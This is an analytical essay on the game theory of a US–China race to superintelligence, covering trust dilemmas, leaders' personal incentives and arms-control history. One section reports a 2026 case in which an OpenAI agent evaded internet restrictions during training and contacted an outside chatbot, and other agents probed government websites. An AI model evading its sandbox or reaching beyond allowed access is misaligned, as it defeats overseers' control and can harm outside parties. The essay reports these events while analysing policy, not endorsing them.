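- $x$ is the chance that a country that keeps a normal pace comes first anyway if its rival accelerates. It is less than a half.
- $c$ is the cost to both countries if either accelerates. If a catastrophe would cost 30 and acceleration made it 10% likely, $c$ would be 3.

When both countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If both keep a normal pace, each can therefore expect $0.5A + 0.5B$. A country that accelerates alone can expect $(1-x)A + xB - c$. Subtracting the first from the second shows that accelerating alone is better when

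$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

The left side is the improvement in the country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much more coming first is worth. If $A$ is 10, $B$ is 2 and $x$ is 0.3, accelerating raises the chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second. The left side is then $0.2 \times 8 = 1.6$. If $c$ is 1, each country does better to accelerate whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If $c$ is 3, the payoffs are:

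| | Belmar keeps a normal pace | Belmar accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia keeps a normal pace | 6, 6 | 1.4, 4.6 |
| Arvia accelerates | 4.6, 1.4 | 3, 3 |

This is a trust dilemma. If Belmar shows restraint, Arvia gets 6 by doing the same and 4.6 by accelerating. But if Belmar accelerates, Arvia gets 3 by accelerating too and 1.4 by keeping a normal pace. That difference of 1.6 would be the same however large $c$ was, because Belmar has already exposed both countries to the danger. Even a risk of human extinction wouldn't change Arvia's best choice against a rival that was certain to race.

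Governments are rarely certain what a rival will do, so Arvia's choice depends on how much it trusts Belmar to hold back. Let $p$ be the probability Arvia assigns to Belmar keeping a normal pace. Arvia gains 1.6 by accelerating, whatever Belmar does. It avoids the loss $c$ by holding back, but only if Belmar holds back too. Restraint is therefore better when $pc > 1.6$, or $p > 1.6/c$. If $c$ is 3, $p$ must be above 53%; if $c$ is 16, it only has to be above 10%. The two countries need less trust as the danger grows, but they always need some. If $c$ is below 1.6, Arvia does better by accelerating even when it is certain that Belmar will hold back.

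The size of $c$ also determines which promises Belmar can believe. In the trust dilemma, Arvia can credibly promise to hold back as long as Belmar does, because it would gain nothing by breaking that promise. A promise to share the gains after winning would not be credible, because Arvia would then be better off keeping everything. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Their proposed agreement instead relies on each state seeing that the other is holding back.

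### Choosing again every year

Countries don't choose once and for all. In a second version of the model, Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive by chance in any round, and until it does, both countries earn money from ordinary AI. Suppose first that each country picks a pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a chance $r$ of arriving each year, mutual restraint is stable when

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\,\bigl[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\bigr] < N - F,$$

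where $N$ is a country's yearly income when both keep a normal pace, and $F$ is its yearly income when it accelerates alone.

With $r$ at 20% and the other numbers as before, restraint is stable at $c = 1$ if it brings in at least 0.15 a year more than accelerating alone. At $c = 3$, it is stable unless accelerating alone brings in at least 0.35 a year more. Money earned on the way to AGI can therefore make restraint more or less stable. If rushed products caused accidents and lost customers, that would favour restraint. But a country whose companies earned far more by releasing better models sooner might race even though it feared AGI itself.

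Two countries can also respond to what the other has done. For example, each could keep a normal pace and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever did. This threat works well if AGI is probably a long way off and both countries gain more in the meantime by being careful than by accelerating together. It works badly when AGI is close, because a country that cheats might win before it suffers any punishment. The threat also works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

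Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repeated play. In his simplest model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game, adding new weapons, or allowing first strikes makes this worse. In his model too, the two countries have reason to cooperate only when they face a common danger, in this case risks that build up over time and threaten both.

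### Four kinds of race

In a 2026 preprint by Roussel and colleagues, which hasn't been peer reviewed, a state may do better to pause even if its rival races. Each of two states chooses whether to pause or race. The winner always keeps control of its superintelligence if it paused, but has an 85% chance of keeping control if it raced. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - W$ to the loser, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses $C$, so a $C$ of 3 means a loss three times as large as the gain from a safe win.

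Racing is faster because it skips safety work. The racer's speed advantage is $b = (1-s)/\sigma$, where $s$ is the chance of keeping control, 85%, and $\sigma$ is the amount of luck in who wins. In Roussel and colleagues' first example, $\sigma$ is 0.1, so $b$ is 1.5. Racing against an equally capable rival that pauses then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

For two equal states, their formulas simplify to two thresholds. A state does better to pause when its rival pauses if

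$$C > \frac{W(1-e^{-b})}{2(1-s)} - 1,$$

and it does better to pause even when its rival races if

$$C > \frac{sW(e^{b}-1)}{2(1-s)} - 1.$$

If the loser gets nothing, the first threshold is $0.777/0.3 - 1$, or about 1.6. The second is $0.85 \times 3.482/0.3 - 1$, or about 8.9. Both are lower if the loser keeps part of the gains:

| What the loser of a safe race gets | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
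|---|---|---|
| Nothing ($W = 1$) | $C$ above 1.6 | $C$ above 8.9 |
| 0.3 of the winner's payoff ($W = 0.7$) | $C$ above 0.8 | $C$ above 5.9 |

The two thresholds separate what Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. When $C$ is below the lower threshold, both states race (Preemption). When $C$ is between the thresholds, each state wants to match the other (Trust). When $C$ is above the upper threshold, both states pause whatever they expect of each other (Safe Harmony).

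The second threshold is so high because pausing alone cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, while the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. The risk of catastrophe falls because the careful state might win. Pausing alone therefore makes sense only if catastrophe would be about nine times as bad as a win would be good.

The fourth world, Subversion, requires one state to be ahead. Suppose $C$ is 3 and Arvia's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Arvia does better to pause even if Belmar races, because it would still win 62% of the time and would keep control when it did. But Belmar races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. With the same $C$, two equal states would be in the world of Trust. In this example, the state that is behind is therefore harder to persuade to pause. If the loser of a safe race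 kept 0.3 of the winner's payoff, Belmar would pause as well, which is an argument for combining restraint with sharing the gains.

These results depend heavily on the 15% risk estimate from Roussel and colleagues, who base it on surveys of researchers and also assume that a state can go faster only by taking more risk. If racing gave the same speed advantage but carried only a 2% risk, the first threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 18. Someone who thinks control will be fairly easy could therefore accept the model and still expect a race.

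Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome than they once did. They point to a March 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause, and to the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park later that year. By May 2024, ten countries and the European Union had agreed to create a network of AI safety institutes. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. These events are good evidence of concern, but weaker evidence that any government thinks the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the gains from winning, since a government can fund a safety institute and still want to win.

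### How likely does catastrophe have to be?

Another way to ask the question is to hold the size of the catastrophe fixed and vary its probability. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, compares building superintelligence alone with nobody building it. Call the value of winning $G$, the loss in a catastrophe $L$, and the chance of catastrophe $d$. If nobody builds, nothing changes, and the payoff is 0. Building alone is worth $(1-d)G - dL$, which is positive only if

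$$d < \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is $1/(1+9)$, or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A state that thinks the risk is above the threshold does better to hold back as long as its rival holds back too.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who thinks restraint can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash argues that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but can't build superintelligence without using it. By the essay's formula, the threshold is 50% only if a catastrophe is no worse than victory is good, which would be an odd valuation if everyone in the winning country might die.

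But Ash also worried about a rival that builds in secret, and the formula doesn't cover that case because it assumes the rival holds back. Suppose the risk is 20% and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If losing is ten times as bad as winning is good, that threshold rises to 81%. The essay is right that fear of losing can't turn this trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear can still make restraint require more trust than two rivals are likely to have.

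The formula also leaves out the possibility that the rival builds later. In the example from Katzke and Futerman described earlier, the United States builds despite a 10% risk of losing control, because it sees a 20% chance that China will build if the United States does not. Leaving aside what it would gain by winning, the United States would build as long as a Chinese victory were more than half as bad as losing control. If China reasons the same way, each country's preparations will make the other think it more likely to build, and both may build even though neither wants to rule the other.

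Katzke and Futerman's payoff table probably contains a slip. It shows a trust dilemma only when read in an unusual order. They appear to have swapped the numbers in the two cells where only one side races. With the numbers swapped back, the table fits their argument.

### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the models' assumptions about what happens when both sides hold back and about the effect of joining a race that has already started.

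| Model | If both hold back | If only the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | One country still reaches AGI, without the cost of acceleration | Racing adds no danger and is always better |
| Roussel and colleagues | One state still builds superintelligence, with no risk | Racing adds some danger and is usually better |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Nobody builds it | Racing adds no danger and is better |

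The first two models are therefore about a safer route to the technology, whereas a lasting ban would require both states to give up the gains. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each of two equal states gets 0.5 on average when both pause, because one of them will eventually win safely. If a ban meant that nobody ever won, and a state thought this no better than coming second, it would prefer the ban to racing alone only if $C$ were above 5.7, instead of 1.6. If the state valued its present situation at 0.5, the threshold would be 1.6 again, so states that are content with their situation have much more reason to accept a permanent ban.

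Abraham and colleagues' other assumption, that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, matters even more for whether expectations can force a race. They mention that a second racer might add to the danger. Suppose a second racer doubles the loss, so that each country loses $2c$ when both accelerate. Accelerating then adds $c$ to Arvia's losses whatever Belmar does, and the trust dilemma disappears. With the numbers used above, Arvia should race if $c$ is below 1.6 and hold back if it is above 1.6, regardless of what it expects Belmar to do.

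Which version is closer to the truth depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If the first superintelligence would prevent any others, only the winner's mistakes matter. But a second project adds risk if the state that came second would still finish its own system, and that system could also escape. It also adds risk if accidents can happen before anyone wins. Some mixture of these cases seems likely, and even a modest extra risk would weaken the claim that a state has to race because its rival does.

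The number of competitors matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies instead of states. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Remedies that help in some conditions include mergers, limits on resources, ways for companies to bind themselves, and a cautious public project. Mergers and a public project would both reduce the number of people who control the technology, so they might make capture easier while making the race safer.

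All these models treat a country as one person, although its leader may value victory differently from its citizens. Most offer a choice between two policies, while real governments can slow down a little or stop for a month. The two countries in the models also usually agree about the risks. In the earlier example, if Arvia thought $c$ was 3 and Belmar thought it was 1, Belmar would accelerate whatever it expected Arvia to do, and Arvia, knowing this, would accelerate too. One government that is unconvinced of the risks is therefore enough to start a race that the other would rather avoid. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes the related point that attacks on AI projects may depend more on what leaders believe about a rival's AI than on what it can do.

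### Two companies' decisions in 2026

AI developers may not gain by racing, though people sometimes take the race itself as proof that they do. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast isn't clearly good for the racers, even if they care only about themselves. A trust dilemma can also produce a race that everyone involved would prefer to stop. More useful evidence comes from cases where a developer had to decide whether to hold back while its competitors kept going.

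In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. It had previously pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

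A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to pause, whether or not it was ahead. Anthropic's rule is closer to the results of Roussel and colleagues, in which a state that is well ahead may pause even if its rival races, while one of two equal states usually won't. Under the rule, Anthropic's restraint also depends on what competitors do, as it would for a company in a trust dilemma. But the change suited Anthropic, which was competing for customers, and a company that simply didn't want to pause could have given the same reason. Any developer that had counted on Anthropic to stop also had less reason to stop after the change.

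OpenAI's pause in training in September is harder to fit into the models. On 20 September, one of its agents got around internet restrictions during a training run and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and stop them from using tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

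OpenAI didn't make its pause conditional on competitors stopping too. A short pause sacrifices much less than the models' all-or-nothing choice suggests, so pausing alone can be reasonable even if rivals keep racing. OpenAI had another flagship model on the market by mid-November. In the earlier example, keeping a normal pace while the rival accelerated cut a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 30%, which lowered its expected payoff by 1.6. A pause that cut the chance only to 48% would lower the expected payoff by $0.02 \times 8$, or 0.16.

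OpenAI also faced some risks that its competitors didn't share. Another escape could have brought it lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of customers. Once a rival is racing, harms that fall on everyone no longer affect the choice between racing and pausing, but harms that fall only on the racer still do. If continuing exposed OpenAI to a private loss of more than 0.16, it did better to pause, whatever it expected Anthropic or Google to do.

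A government could slow down the companies under its laws by making each of them pay for the risks it takes. That would work even if the companies didn't trust one another. The United States and China have no court above them that could do the same, so OpenAI's pause is better evidence about companies than about states. A state might still pause alone if its own systems frightened it enough, but mainly for as long as it expected to lose little of its lead.

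## Do leaders gain from a race that their countries lose by?

Models of an AI race usually treat each state as one person. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own model. They point out that the party in power in the United States is also trying to keep the presidency, which it must defend every four years. It may therefore choose a policy that brings benefits soon over one that would serve the country better in the long run.

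A leader may also race because, like Arvia's president, he values victory more than his country does. Economists studied this problem in war long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Political bias

In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli measure how far a leader's interests differ from his country's. A leader's political bias is his share of what the country would gain from a war, divided by his share of what it puts at risk. A king who would keep 15% of the spoils but owns 5% of the wealth at stake has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 faces the same balance of gains and losses as his country. Glory or a better chance of re-election can raise the bias, while fear of losing office after a defeat can lower it below 1.

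In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning a war. Fighting costs each side 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. A country that attacks can expect to gain 20 (half of 40) and lose 30 (the cost of 10, plus half of 40), so an unbiased leader stays at peace. A leader with a bias of 3 counts the gain as 60 and attacks.

The other country can pay him not to fight. Jackson and Morelli assume that he keeps the same share of a payment as of the spoils, so he also counts a payment three times over. A payment of 10 is therefore enough to make up for the 30 he would give up by keeping the peace. War would cost the other country 10 on average, so an unbiased leader there will pay up to 10, and peace is just possible. With a bias of 4, the first leader would want 12.5, which is more than the other leader will pay, so the two countries fight.

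Jackson and Morelli show that two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war, provided the recipient can commit to peace afterwards. Such a payment exists because war destroys wealth that the two countries would save by avoiding it. If the leaders are biased enough, no payment will prevent the war, even though the countries would lose less with a deal.

Without that commitment, even two unbiased leaders may fight. A payment can also backfire by making the recipient stronger. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 8 prevents war but a payment of 10 leads to it, because the larger payment raises the recipient's chance of winning much more. The plan to share AI discoveries with a rival, described earlier, carries a similar risk.

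Bias also makes it harder to buy restraint with shared gains. Suppose the payment in the first example reached ordinary citizens, perhaps as new medicines. The leader with a bias of 3 would count it only once, so he would want 30, and the other country won't pay more than 10. Paying him personally would be much cheaper, but it would hand the gains to a small group, which people who worry about capture want to prevent. Jackson and Morelli note that two biased leaders would even like to exchange payments, because each gains a larger share of what his country receives than he loses of what it pays. The two presidents in the earlier example, who let each other use a joint AI system against their own people, would be making this kind of bargain.

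Citizens sometimes have reason to choose a biased leader, because he can extract better terms. In the first example, a country gets nothing from an unbiased neighbour if its own leader is also unbiased, and 10 if his bias is 3. But if the citizens misjudge the stakes, and the winner could take 60 instead of 40, the same leader would go to war. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* extends the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time. In that version, a country that can choose its leader always chooses one biased towards war, and the war sometimes comes only after a long delay. Since nobody knows how much a country would gain from superintelligence, voters who picked a hawk to frighten a rival into concessions could easily get a race instead.

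### How much risk would a leader accept?

The same idea applies to superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Arvia's citizens think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. By the formula given earlier, they want to hold back if Belmar is holding back and the risk of catastrophe is above 10%. Arvia's president fears a catastrophe as much as they do, but he values winning five times as much because he would rule alone afterwards. His threshold is 5/(5 + 9), or about 36%. If the risk is between 10% and 36%, he races against his country's interest.

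But Forethought warns that the project's director or a company boss might end up in control instead. Suppose the president has only a one-in-five chance of ending up in control if his country wins, and a victory that puts someone else in charge is worth nothing to him. Winning is then worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 to him, the same as to his country, and his threshold falls back to 10%.

Other circumstances move the threshold too. In the table, ruling alone is worth 5 to the president and prison is worth −1.

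| The president's situation | He holds back if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| He values winning as his country does | 10% |
| He is sure to rule alone if Arvia wins | 36% |
| He has a one-in-five chance of ruling alone, and otherwise gets nothing | 10% |
| He has a one-in-five chance of ruling alone, and otherwise goes to prison | 2% |
| He is sure to rule alone if Arvia wins, but already has power worth 3 to him | 14% |
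| He is sure to rule alone if Arvia wins, and goes to prison if he holds back | 43% |

Safeguards against capture could therefore slow a race as well. If parliament, the courts and several companies shared control of the system, the president couldn't expect to rule alone, so he would have no private reason to accept more risk than his country would. But he would still race if the country had reason to.

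However, people who compete for power tend to overrate their chances. Suppose the president, the project's director and the company's chief executive each put their own chance of ending up in control at 60%. They can't all be right, but with these payoffs each would accept a risk of up to 25%. A president who worries about being pushed aside might also take personal charge of the project instead of slowing it down.

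Jackson and Morelli suggest that democracies rarely fight one another because their leaders tend to be less biased. A president can't normally keep much of what his country wins in a war, because he has to answer to voters and courts afterward. Winning a race to superintelligence could free him from both, so a leader whose bias would be close to 1 in an ordinary war might have a much larger one in this race.

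### What leaders personally risk and hope for

Leaders usually survive the wars they start, but they wouldn't survive a catastrophe that killed everyone. This is the strongest private reason for a leader to hold back. He is still biased towards racing, though, because he risks the same loss as his citizens and has more to gain. Smaller disasters also deter him less, since he might expect to live through, for example, an engineered epidemic that killed a tenth of the population.

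A leader who is secure in office has more to lose than one struggling to stay there. In the table, a president who already has power worth 3 to him stops at 14% instead of 36%. Jackson and Morelli similarly find that a conqueror's bias falls as he wins wars, because he owns more of what the next war would put at risk.

Short terms of office, by contrast, can give leaders a reason to rush. A president with two years left gets sole control only if the project succeeds before he leaves. Three years of safety work would delay the country by three years, but the president would lose everything he hoped to gain. If success were ten years away, he would have little chance of capturing anything. He might still encourage a race, because the investment and construction jobs would come during his term and the worst dangers after it.

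Old age can also make a leader impatient. Suppose waiting 15 years would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 2%, and a superintelligence that stayed under control would give everyone alive at the time another century of life. A 40-year-old with a 95% chance of living another 15 years has about a 93% chance of getting the extra century if the country waits, and 80% if it builds at once. An 80-year-old president with a 10% chance of living that long has about a 10% chance of getting the extra century if the country waits, and also 80% if it builds at once. If he cares only about his own lifespan, he will want to build at once.

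Some leaders think about living longer. In September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing organ transplants and long life. Xi mentioned predictions that people might live to 150 this century. One overheard conversation doesn't show that either man would take risks with AI to extend his life. The hope of a longer life is a reason for a leader to want superintelligence soon, whoever builds it, but it is a reason to beat a rival only if the leader thinks the rival would keep the resulting medical advances to itself.

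### What war shows about leaders' choices

No leader has yet had to decide whether to build superintelligence, so the closest evidence comes from decisions about war. Some of it is about whether politicians act differently when they share the burdens of war.

McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023), in *No Kin in the Game*, compared members of the US Congress who had draft-age sons with members who had daughters of the same age. A child's sex is mostly luck, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Having a draft-age son made legislators 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, and their support recovered once the son was too old to be drafted. The data, described in the 2017 working paper, cover 9,210 children of 3,693 legislators who served during the two world wars, the Korean War and the Vietnam War.

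This is good evidence that politicians care more about a cost when it falls on their own families. That is encouraging for restraint, since no leader's family could escape an AI that killed everyone. But a congressman with a 19-year-old son knew exactly who might have to fight, whereas loss of control is a disputed danger with no known date, and it would restrain only leaders who believed in it. Leaders could also expect their own families to avoid many of the lesser harms, such as mass unemployment. The study is also about votes on conscription, so it is weaker evidence about a president's decision to start a war.

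In *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found that war doesn't always leave a leader worse off, and that a country's political institutions affect how much the leader gains or loses. This matters for race models because many explanations of war assume that everyone who decides on it loses by it.

A leader's incentives for conflict seem to depend heavily on how they expect to lose power. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, distinguishes leaders who leave because of ill health, by regular means such as an election, or by irregular removal, as in a coup. What happens to them afterward depends heavily on how they leave. Chiozza and Goemans argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* that a leader who expects to leave by election has little to gain and much to lose from a conflict, while the reverse is true for one who expects a coup or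 a revolution. They tested this on more than 80 years of international conflicts and on the history of Central American leaders from 1848 to 1918.

Debs and Goemans (2010) built the idea into a model of bargaining in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*. In their model, a leader makes more concessions for peace when the outcome has less effect on whether he stays in power, and when he has less to fear from losing power. They report that the model successfully predicts which kinds of dictatorship get involved in wars.

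If a race for superintelligence resembles a war, the leaders with the most reason to gamble are those who expect a coup or imprisonment. They would also gain the most from loyal machines, and might be more willing to hold back if they could retire safely. In July 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts. According to this research, that should give a president less reason to take desperate risks to stay in power. It could also make him less afraid to misuse AI while in office, so the ruling's overall effect on capture is unclear.

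The comparison with war has weaknesses. Voters soon notice the casualties and taxes of a war, whereas an AI race begins with rising share prices and new data centres, so elections may restrain a leader much less in a race than in a war. Countries whose leaders fear coups also tend to have other problems, such as hostile neighbours and weak armies, which make it hard to isolate the effect of the leader's fear. None of these wars threatened to kill everyone, including the leaders on both sides, and that threat is the main reason to expect leaders to be more careful with superintelligence.

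### A dispute over who would control AGI

People building AI have already argued about whether one of them might end up controlling it. In 2017 the founders of OpenAI, then a nonprofit, were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise more money. Many of their emails became public in 2024 through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman.

In one email, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected a board of at least 12 people, and more if the board ended up deciding the fate of the world. On 20 September 2017, Ilya Sutskever replied on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder, that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but Sutskever thought the negotiation had shown that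 control was extremely important to Musk.

Sutskever reminded Musk that they were both worried about an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind. He argued that it would be a bad idea to set up a company that let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email, he asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018.

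OpenAI's founders had wanted to stop a rival from gaining sole control, and within two years they suspected one another of seeking it. Colleagues can also lower a leader's chance of ending up in charge. In the founders' dispute, Musk needed Sutskever and Brockman, who could refuse to work for him, and he didn't get the control he had asked for.

It proves much less about anyone's motives. A founder may want control of a company for ordinary business reasons, especially if he is paying for it. Sutskever was describing the other side in a tense negotiation, and the emails became public through a lawsuit between the people who wrote them. They also concern a small company that did not have AGI. A president's subordinates would find it harder to leave, and their leaving might not matter to him once AI could do their jobs.

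### What Chinese leaders say about control

Chinese leaders have often called for AI to stay under control. In October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to always remain under human control. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. That April, at the Politburo study session where he stressed self-reliance, Xi also called for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable".

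These statements suggest that China's leaders see some danger in AI that nobody can control, as the case for mutual restraint requires. But Chinese officials also use the word for "controllable", *kekong*, in the phrase "independent and controllable", which describes technology that doesn't rely on foreign suppliers. Chinese rules also require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", which is a matter of political control. A leader who wanted to capture the gains of superintelligence would also want it to be controllable.

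Agreements about human control have the same problem. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Xi and Trump agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. Both promises would make it less likely that a machine starts a war by itself, but neither prevents one human from making all the decisions.

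Public statements are also easy to make. It would mean more if China's leaders had turned down a capability they wanted because they weren't sure they could control it, but there is no public record of that.

Xi's own position gives him reasons both to race and to hold back. He has no term limit, so he is in less of a hurry than a president with two years left, and he already has much of the power that superintelligence might bring him. But he is less likely than most leaders to lose control of a project to a company. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of the financial firm Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. If Xi can control company bosses, he is more likely to end up controlling a Chinese superintelligence, and so has more to gain from building one.

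The army is harder to judge. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. The official reason was corruption. If Xi also doubted their loyalty, machines that obeyed him would be more useful to him than his public caution about AI suggests.

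## Can rival states verify and keep an agreement?

A leader who wanted loyal machines could sign an agreement to hold back, then keep building them in secret. Other countries would have to find out early enough to respond. Governments have faced this problem before, with battleships, atomic bombs and biological weapons.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships, and each expected the others to build more. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them under construction. He also listed the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return.

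The treaty of February 1922 limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had wanted 7 tons for every 10 American ones, but the Americans knew it would settle for 6, because Herbert Yardley's code-breakers were reading its telegrams. The Americans also agreed not to build new fortifications in Guam or the Philippines, which made their fleet less threatening to Japan.

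The treaty had no inspectors, but governments had to tell one another the main dimensions of each new ship. Foreign naval attachés could roughly check the figures, because a battleship took years to build in a well-known shipyard. The signatories broadly kept to the limits on battleships until the treaty expired at the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice. They competed in cruisers instead, since the treaty capped the size of a cruiser but not the number, and a second treaty addressed that in 1930. Emily Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), gives much of the credit for the first treaty to the political agreements about the Pacific that the countries made at the same conference.

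Some navies cheated on the size of their cruisers. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* went to Gibraltar for repairs, and the British found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. After the treaty expired, Japan built the *Yamato*, the largest battleship in history, behind screens. American intelligence knew that Japan was building new battleships, but underestimated the *Yamato*'s size and guns for most of the Second World War. So a country can partly hide even a very large object if nobody has a right to ask about it.

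### The German atomic bomb

The Allies had no agreement with Germany about atomic weapons and overestimated its programme. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Many of the scientists who later worked on the American bomb had fled Hitler, and they feared that Germany was ahead.

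According to Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the German army concluded in early 1942 that atomic weapons wouldn't arrive in time to affect the war. Germany kept only a modest research effort. The United States began building on an industrial scale the same year.

The Allies relied on spies, intercepted messages and guesses about what German physicists were doing. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany had a large programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, didn't want to stake the war on that assessment. That November an Allied mission called Alsos captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project after learning this, but nearly everyone else stayed,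 and the United States tested its bomb in July 1945.

Groves's caution was reasonable, because wrongly assuming that Hitler had no bomb would have been a far worse mistake. But the case shows that a government can race against a project that barely exists, and carry on after learning the truth. It also shows how inspection could help a country that really was holding back to prove it.

### The Baruch Plan

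In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step, from uranium mining onward, and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the control system was working.

The Soviet Union replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, then discuss control. The American plan would have required the Soviets to open up their country while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviets wanted those bombs destroyed before anyone could check whether they were building their own. In December the commission considering the American plan approved it by ten votes to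 none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and spies inside the Manhattan Project were helping him. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), doubts that a different American approach would have changed his mind. American officials expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

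Nobody has superintelligence yet, so if the United States and China made an agreement now, neither would have to give up a finished weapon first. They would still have to decide what the United States should do with its better models and larger stock of chips, and whether China should accept inspectors before or after the United States acts.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promised not to develop, make or keep biological weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of breaking the convention could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

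The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas report that much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and also made medical products. They also write that some Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating too.

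In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory but couldn't prove it, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The clearest evidence about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Negotiators later spent years on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would expose American secrets without catching cheats.

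### When arms control works

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains this difficulty as a trade-off between transparency and security. A country needs to show enough to prove it is keeping the agreement, but what it shows may help a rival attack it. If no level of inspection can prove compliance without helping a rival attack, both countries may prefer to pay for an arms race.

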